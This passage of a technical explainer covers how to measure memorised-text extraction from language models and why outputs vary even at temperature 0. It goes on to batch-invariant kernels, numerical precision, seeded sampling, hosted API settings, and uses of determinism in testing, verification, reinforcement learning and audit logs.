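2. In a single pass, the model computes the next-token probabilities at every position. It doesn't have to generate anything, because the next token is already there.
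3. The auditor applies the decoding rule to each set of probabilities, for instance by keeping the top 40 tokens and rescaling.
4. The auditor reads off the probability of each actual suffix token and multiplies them.

Researchers call the second step teacher forcing. If the tokens of a three-token suffix get probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, then p_z is their product, 0.34, and ten draws would reproduce the suffix at least once about 98% of the time. If another token had a probability of 0.5 at the second position, a greedy test would classify the passage as not extractable.

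This removes most of the conflict between repeatability and variety for this kind of audit. The calculation involves no random draws, so two auditors with the same model and software should get practically the same number, even though it describes what sampling would produce. It is also less sensitive than a greedy test to small rounding differences, which can redirect a greedy answer but change p_z only slightly. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones.

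To use this method, an auditor needs the probabilities of specific tokens, which some providers don't return, and must specify the exact wording to check. There are many ways to say that an author writes historical fiction, and a low probability for one sentence doesn't rule out the others. A test such as TOFU therefore still requires sampling answers and judging their meaning, though an auditor could score the original sentence first as a quick check.

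### Whole books

Scoring a passage takes little compute, so researchers can examine an entire book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, took a 100-token passage at each position, and calculated the probability of its second half given its first. They counted the second half as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token over 50 tokens.

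Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The models in the table all had these books in their training data.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
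| Pythia 12B, same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the models memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B's average extraction rate for random passages from the whole collection was only about 0.6%, but it had memorised a few of the books almost completely. A novelist therefore can't use the average to judge whether a model contains their book.

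The prompt can matter as much as the decoding rule. In Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A low figure therefore applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor tried.

To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no suffix came close to the threshold.

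The test supplies half of each passage from the original, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that a user can obtain the book. The researchers therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search with a width of 8 and had Llama 3.1 70B write 50 tokens at a time, feeding its own text back to it. When the model's output ended after a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. This produced an almost exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 means the words match perfectly.

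This was an extreme case, but it shows that deterministic decoding can sometimes recover more than a user would expect from the sampled probabilities. Under sampling, a single unusual draw breaks the copy, but beam search doesn't choose tokens at random. A passage with a p_z of 0.1% takes about a thousand sampled attempts on average, but beam search may produce it, or a close copy, in one. Anyone who can choose the decoding rule may therefore need fewer attempts than the (n, p) measure gives for sampling.

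### Copies with small changes

The tests described so far count only exact matches, so they miss a copy that differs from the original by one comma, even though it infringes a novelist's rights or exposes a patient's diagnosis just as much. For example, Llama 1 13B reproduced one suffix from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with a probability of 14.3%. The greedy continuation, with a probability of 14.8%, was a slightly altered copy, so a greedy test for exact matches did not count the suffix as extracted.

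There are too many close copies of a passage to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two positions. Sampling avoids listing them, but reliably estimating a probability near 0.1% can take about 100,000 draws per passage.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate this risk with less computation. Its version of beam search keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. It finally returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities under top-k sampling. The auditor picks out those within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original and adds up their probabilities.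 For the *Gatsby* suffix, the total was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact copy.

The total is a lower bound because it leaves out any close copies that the search missed. It stays the same whenever the search returns the same continuations, and computing it takes about as much computation as sampling 20 answers. In one test on a passage with a probability of about 1%, the total was 89% of the figure obtained from 10,000 samples, while 20 samples contained no close copy. Beam search returns nearly identical results, which makes it a poor source of story ideas but useful here, because the auditor wants to find all the likely variants of one text.

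The researchers applied both kinds of matching to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The table gives the share that counted as extracted.

| Test | Exact copies | Up to five token changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

A greedy test that accepted small changes found slightly more passages than the probability test with exact matching. An auditor who can only get greedy answers can therefore find much of what an exact greedy test would miss by accepting near matches, although this still doesn't show how often a user would see each passage. On newer Wikipedia articles that the model had never seen, match rates stayed near zero.

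### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A match is good evidence of memorisation only if the text would otherwise be hard to produce. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it, which models can do just as well with text that was not in their training data. Very short suffixes cause a milder version of the same problem. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.5% of 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also about 1.8% of those from articles written later. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable text.

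Their solution serves the same purpose as the retrained control in the unlearning tests. The auditor collects passages that resemble the suspected ones in source, style and length but can't have been in the training data, and scores them in the same way. Suppose there are 999 such passages and the auditor accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. The threshold is then the tenth-highest of their scores, and a suspected passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher. If the two groups are comparable, the test will wrongly count a passage the model never saw as memorised at most 1% of the time. A passage that scores at or below the threshold may still be memorised, because another prompt might bring it out.

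This comparison can reveal memorisation at probabilities too low to detect by sampling in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B and whole books, the thresholds for 50-token suffixes fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A suffix with a probability just above 10⁻²¹ can be convincing evidence that the model learned from the book, since comparable unseen text is even less probable. But a 90% chance of generating that suffix would require about 2.3 × 10²¹ attempts, or more than 70,000 years at a billion attempts per second.

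Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractable only if it passes the comparison and a realistic number of attempts is almost certain to produce it. This distinction affects what an auditor reports. In a dispute over what a model learned, the tiny probabilities count as evidence. A developer deciding whether a product is safe to release needs to know how many attempts users can make under the decoding rules the product allows.

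## Sending one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that a system returns the same greedy answer every time, but many systems don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random matched less than 8% of the time.

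All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. Later splits of the same kind produced the rest of the 80 distinct outputs.

### How other people's requests change an answer

The cause is a chain of four steps:

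1. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.
2. A server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), known as kernels, change their method with the size of the batch. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split one request's sum among several cores and then add the partial sums.
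3. This changes the order of addition, and with it the rounding, so the logits come out slightly different.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, the difference can reverse their order, and the greedy answer continues differently from there.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example of the last step in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run that was the same up to that point, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

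Thinking Machines Lab argues that answers to the same prompt vary because the other requests on the server vary. A common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the machine adds their results as they arrive, but the usual kernels for generating text don't add numbers this way. The lab's engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return the same answers, but a user can't control what other people send. Servers that use other kinds of processor have the same problem.

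### Kernels that ignore the size of the batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order however many other requests share the batch. In attention, the step where a model combines information from earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of parts at another time. A batch-invariant kernel always uses the same part size, such as 256 tokens, which gives three parts of 256 and a last part with the remaining 232. When Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

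The batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't switch to whichever method is fastest for the current batch. In a speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds by default and 55 seconds with their first version. An improved attention kernel reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

The test used vLLM, which along with SGLang is one of the two best-known programs for running open-weight models on a server. Both now have a deterministic mode based on this idea. Soon after the original test, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller slowdown for SGLang. More recent measurements by Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, and in *BlockLock* (2026) show that the slowdown can be much larger.

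| Measured by | Program and set-up | Time compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, Qwen3 8B, one GPU | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3 8B, one GPU | 1.3 times on average |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B, one GPU | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, two larger models, four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, two larger models, four GPUs | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
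| *BlockLock* | vLLM, Qwen3 8B and 14B | more than 2 times |

The studies measured time in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The highest figures come from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the server could answer them in deterministic mode. A 40% slowdown may not matter to a researcher who runs a small model overnight, but a threefold slowdown probably would matter to a company with many users. A request that needs deterministic output can also slow down other users' requests. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single such request forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%.

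This slowdown may not last. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the default. *BlockLock* keeps the shape of the batch constant, which added 5.4% to 6.9% overhead. *CoRun* (2026) also controls the shapes that the kernels receive and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. All these figures come from the methods' developers.

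A deterministic mode also doesn't work equally well for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared complete sets of logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, the modes of both programs failed some comparisons of every kind, and when vLLM processed the same prompt in pieces of a different size, none of the 90 comparisons matched. A mismatch in the logits often leaves the text unchanged. But vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still calls the feature a beta, and Gemma 3 isn't on its list of validated models, so anyone who needs exact repetition should test the mode on the model they use.

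### Numerical precision and benchmark scores

Rounding less also reduces the variation. Most models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which stores 7 binary digits of a number after the leading one. FP16, also 16-bit, stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. More digits make rounding differences smaller and less likely to reverse the ranking of two tokens.

To measure the effect on benchmark scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

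| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models, whose long answers give near-ties more chances to occur. The first model's answers to the same AIME problem also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points, which explains part of the gap between the two benchmarks.

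Scores on larger sets of easier problems vary much less, even when the text changes. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3 30B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K at three levels of server load, using SGLang's default mode. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A researcher who needs only the overall score would gain almost nothing here from making the outputs identical.

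FP32 makes rounding errors less likely to change which token ranks first, but it doesn't fix the order of addition. Batch-invariant kernels do fix the order, but only for a given type of hardware and software version. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that changing the number format can also change the output. Two laboratories that both use greedy decoding may therefore get different texts if one uses BF16 and the other uses FP32.

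Full FP32 needs twice as much memory as 16-bit precision, so Yuan and colleagues wrote a version of vLLM that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. They recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but they advise researchers with enough computing power to sample several times and report the mean with error bars.

### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure this variation from outside the system. A system's background temperature is the temperature at which a system without numerical noise would vary as much as this one does at temperature 0. It is an average over the server's operating conditions, such as load and hardware.

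To estimate how much GPT-4.1 nano's answers vary at temperature 0, researchers sent it 200 questions, 100 times each, and stopped each answer at 32 tokens. For each question, they calculated the share of answers that exactly matched the most common one. They then ran a small model under stable conditions at many temperatures to find the one that gave the most similar set of shares. That temperature was 0.05 with SmolLM3 3B and 0.10 with Llama 3.2 3B, and they report the average, 0.075. Tests with 30 questions gave 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.

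These are pilot figures for models that are now old, and the estimate for GPT-4.1 nano doubles when the reference model changes. The limit of 32 tokens is a more serious problem. Qwen3-235B's texts about Feynman didn't differ until the 103rd token, so this method would have given that prompt a background temperature of 0. Claude Sonnet 4 may have scored 0 only because its answers were too short to diverge.

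### Why accidental variation can't replace sampling

Rounding errors can only swap tokens that are almost equally probable, so even 80 different texts at temperature 0 can leave out much of the model's range. Even at a temperature of 0.075, the highest average reported by Messina and Scotta, a token half as probable as the top one is only about one ten-thousandth as likely to be drawn. If a harmful answer begins with a token that has a probability of 0.01, and the top token has 0.6, no plausible rounding error will produce that answer. Sending the prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 will then give only safe answers, whereas 1,000 sampled answers would almost certainly include one that starts with that token.

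The frequencies are also a poor guide to the model's probabilities. Since rounding was enough to reverse the order of the two continuations about Feynman's birthplace, their first tokens must have been almost equally probable, and sampling at temperature 1 would have chosen them about equally often. The split of 992 to 8 reflects how often the server's load changed which token ranked first. Under a heavier load, it might have been 600 to 400.

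The runs also aren't independent, because requests in the same batch go through the same kernels and can get the same rounding. The formula for the chance of seeing an output at least once therefore doesn't apply to them. The tester also can't reproduce a particular text, because no setting records the conditions that produced it. Accidental variation thus prevents exact repetition without providing a sample of what the model might write.

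### Replaying a sampled answer from its seed

Exact repetition doesn't require greedy decoding, because a system with fixed numerics can replay a sampled answer from its seed. But the random numbers must not depend on the batch either. An ordinary random number generator serves all the requests in a batch, so a request may get different numbers when it has different neighbours. LMSYS solved this in SGLang by calculating the numbers for each request from that request's own seed. For every token v, the program derives a number u_v between 0 and 1 from the seed and picks the token with the highest value of

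z_v / T + g_v, where g_v = −ln(−ln u_v)

Here z_v is the token's logit and T the temperature, as before. The added term g_v is called Gumbel noise, and it ensures that each token has the highest total with exactly its softmax probability. Take the three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, at temperature 1. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, can serve as logits. If the seed produces the random numbers 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, the noise terms are 0.37, 1.50 and −0.19. The totals are −0.14, 0.30 and −2.49, so the program picks the second token, and it will do so again whenever it gets the same seed and the same logits.

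With many seeds, a tester can build a varied set of answers and rerun any of them. Each rerun requires a record of the seed, the exact model, the software version, the hardware and the decoding settings. Unless the numerics are fixed, the same seed can produce a different answer, because a rounding difference can also reverse the order of two tokens whose totals are nearly equal.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* recommends using different seeds to get varied answers. It also states that deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the request specifies another. Someone who turns the mode on, sets the temperature to 1 and sends a prompt 200 times without choosing seeds will get the same answer every time, and may wrongly conclude that the model's answers never vary.

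Xin and colleagues tested how reliably seeded answers can be reproduced. With their own method, all 512 answers to GSM8K problems, sampled at temperature 1, were identical when rerun in other batches. SGLang's deterministic mode also reproduced its answers when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. But when one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p, the seeded answers changed in all 20 tests. A tester who uses that mode can avoid this problem by putting differently sampled requests in separate batches.

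### What hosted services accept and promise

Customers of a hosted model can't choose its kernels, so they depend on the settings the provider offers. Cohere accepts both a temperature and a seed. In its documentation, Cohere promises the same tokens for consecutive requests with the same seed, but warns that a model update may invalidate the seed. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI's models on Azure, promises only a best effort. Answers may differ even if the seed and the provider's reported configuration are the same, and longer answers generally differ more.

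Some newer models no longer offer these controls. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older interface for chat models and left it out of the newer one. Another post, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, includes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.1 because GPT-5 nano supports only the default of 1. According to Braintrust, which makes software for testing models, GPT-5.1 and later versions accept a temperature only with reasoning switched off.

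Anthropic has also removed the sampling settings, including temperature, from Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to April 2026. A bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, quotes the error "temperature is deprecated for this model". OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, confirms the removal.

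A tester who gets an error message knows that something is wrong. The recent Gemini Flash models that accept a temperature but ignore it are riskier, because a tester could unknowingly publish sampled answers as greedy ones. With any of these models, the realistic goal is to reproduce how often each outcome occurs.

### Debugging, regression tests and replay

Exact repetition is most useful to the people who build the software. If a program returns the same text every time, any difference after a change must come from the change. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the developer monishver11 describes a vLLM test that relies on this to check speculative decoding, which saves time by having a small model propose several tokens that the large model checks together. Speculative decoding isn't supposed to alter the result, so the test runs a prompt at temperature 0 with and without it and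 requires the two texts to be identical. On one type of GPU, the test failed intermittently even with batch-invariant mode on. The failures led to a separate report that batch invariance breaks on older GPUs under certain speed optimisations. If the test hadn't required an exact match, developers could have dismissed the difference as noise.

An exact-match test is useful for checking changes that should not affect the output at all. It is a poor way to judge whether a new version is as good as the old one, because a harmless kernel change can alter the wording of hundreds of outputs but almost none of the answers, much as a change in load did on GSM8K. An exact match also doesn't show that the output is correct, just as a judge's consistency doesn't show that its judgments are correct.

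A deterministic system also lets a developer replay an incident. If a customer complains about a dangerous answer, and the company has the prompt, the seed and the same software, an engineer can regenerate the answer and examine the model's internals as it writes the sentence in question. Qin and colleagues cite the ability to reproduce a single request, regardless of the server's load at the time, as a reason for deterministic systems.

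Replay is less useful for testing a fix. If the answer had a 2% chance of appearing, almost any edit to the prompt will make it disappear under the same seed, because the edit changes the probabilities and the same random numbers now select different tokens. The engineer has to sample both the old and new prompts many times and compare how often the answer appears. Reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes a few thousand samples from each prompt.

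### Checking which model a provider ran

A customer who pays for a large model might receive answers from a smaller or compressed one. Xin and colleagues note that if the model's files are public and the system is deterministic, anyone with the same hardware and settings can rerun the request and compare the results bit by bit. Comparing token probabilities is a stricter test than comparing text, because a compressed model can write the same greedy text as the original on many prompts.

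The check works only with the same model, GPU arrangement and kernel settings, so the provider has to disclose all of these, along with the seed if the answer was sampled. Outsiders can't check a closed model this way because they don't have its files. Xin and colleagues cite two methods, TOPLOC and DiFR, that verify a provider's work even when numerical noise prevents exact repetition. But anyone using a method that tolerates small differences has to decide how large a difference is suspicious, and a bitwise comparison avoids that decision.

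### Reinforcement learning with identical probabilities

In reinforcement learning, developers need both exactness and variety. A sampler program generates several different answers to each problem, and a trainer program adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more probable. In the simplest form, called "on-policy" training, the answers come from the same model that the trainer is adjusting. In practice, the two programs use different kernels and compute slightly different probabilities, so the trainer uses answers that its own version of the model would have generated at slightly different rates.

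Small differences can build up over a long answer. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% lower than the sampler's for each of 1,000 tokens, its probability for the whole answer would be about 37% of the sampler's (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel out, but Xin and colleagues found that with default software the trainer matched the sampler's probability exactly on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens.

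Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. When the sampling and training programs computed different probabilities for the same answers and the trainer didn't correct for the difference, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the trainer corrected for it by weighting answers according to the ratio of the two probabilities. It also went smoothly without the correction when both programs computed identical probabilities, which made the KL divergence between them exactly 0.

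Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. With default software, its average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and its one-sample score on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. The run with identical probabilities reached a reward of 0.843 and was still stable at step 600, but it took 18% more time per token. They compared only one run of each kind, but the mechanism is well understood and the result agrees with the earlier one.

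Deterministic sampling also makes a training run repeatable. LMSYS trained Qwen3 8B twice with the same seeds and got identical training curves, even though the model sampled its answers at a temperature above 0. A developer who changes one setting can be sure that any difference in the curves comes from that setting.

### Audit trails and the case for simply keeping logs

Some researchers also recommend exact repetition for regulated work. Messina and Scotta suggest that a company could report a low background temperature to support claims of consistency in an audit, and *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* mentions audit trails as a reason to care about exact replay. Neither describes a bank or hospital that relies on replay to satisfy a regulator. The uses listed in vLLM's documentation are debugging, reinforcement learning, and testing and validation in larger systems. *LLM-42*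 also says deterministic output is used mostly for debugging and verification.

A regulated company might not need reproducible output if it saves the model's answers. A saved copy shows what a model told a patient last March, whatever the temperature was. A replay could show only that the model would produce this answer from the same prompt and seed, not that the patient received it. The saved copy also remains available after the model is retired. AWS guarantees access to Claude Opus 4.7 only until April 2027, and after that a customer may be unable to replay the prompt.

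An engineer can also do much of the technical investigation from a log. With access to the model, they can calculate the probability of every token in the saved answer, as auditors do with memorised passages. These probabilities may differ slightly from the original ones, but seldom by enough to matter. Exact replay is still useful when numerical error is the suspected fault, or when someone doubts that the log is genuine and wants to check that the stated model could have produced it.

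Replay is hardest for agents, models that carry out a task over many turns using other software. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, from the documentation of the verl training library, explains that outside tools take a different amount of time on each run, so the order in which requests reach the server can't be fixed. It recommends single-turn tasks to anyone who needs bitwise repetition. A web page or database may also have changed since the original run. To reconstruct what an agent did, an investigator therefore needs a log of every tool call and its result, because a seed can reproduce only the model's part of the exchange.
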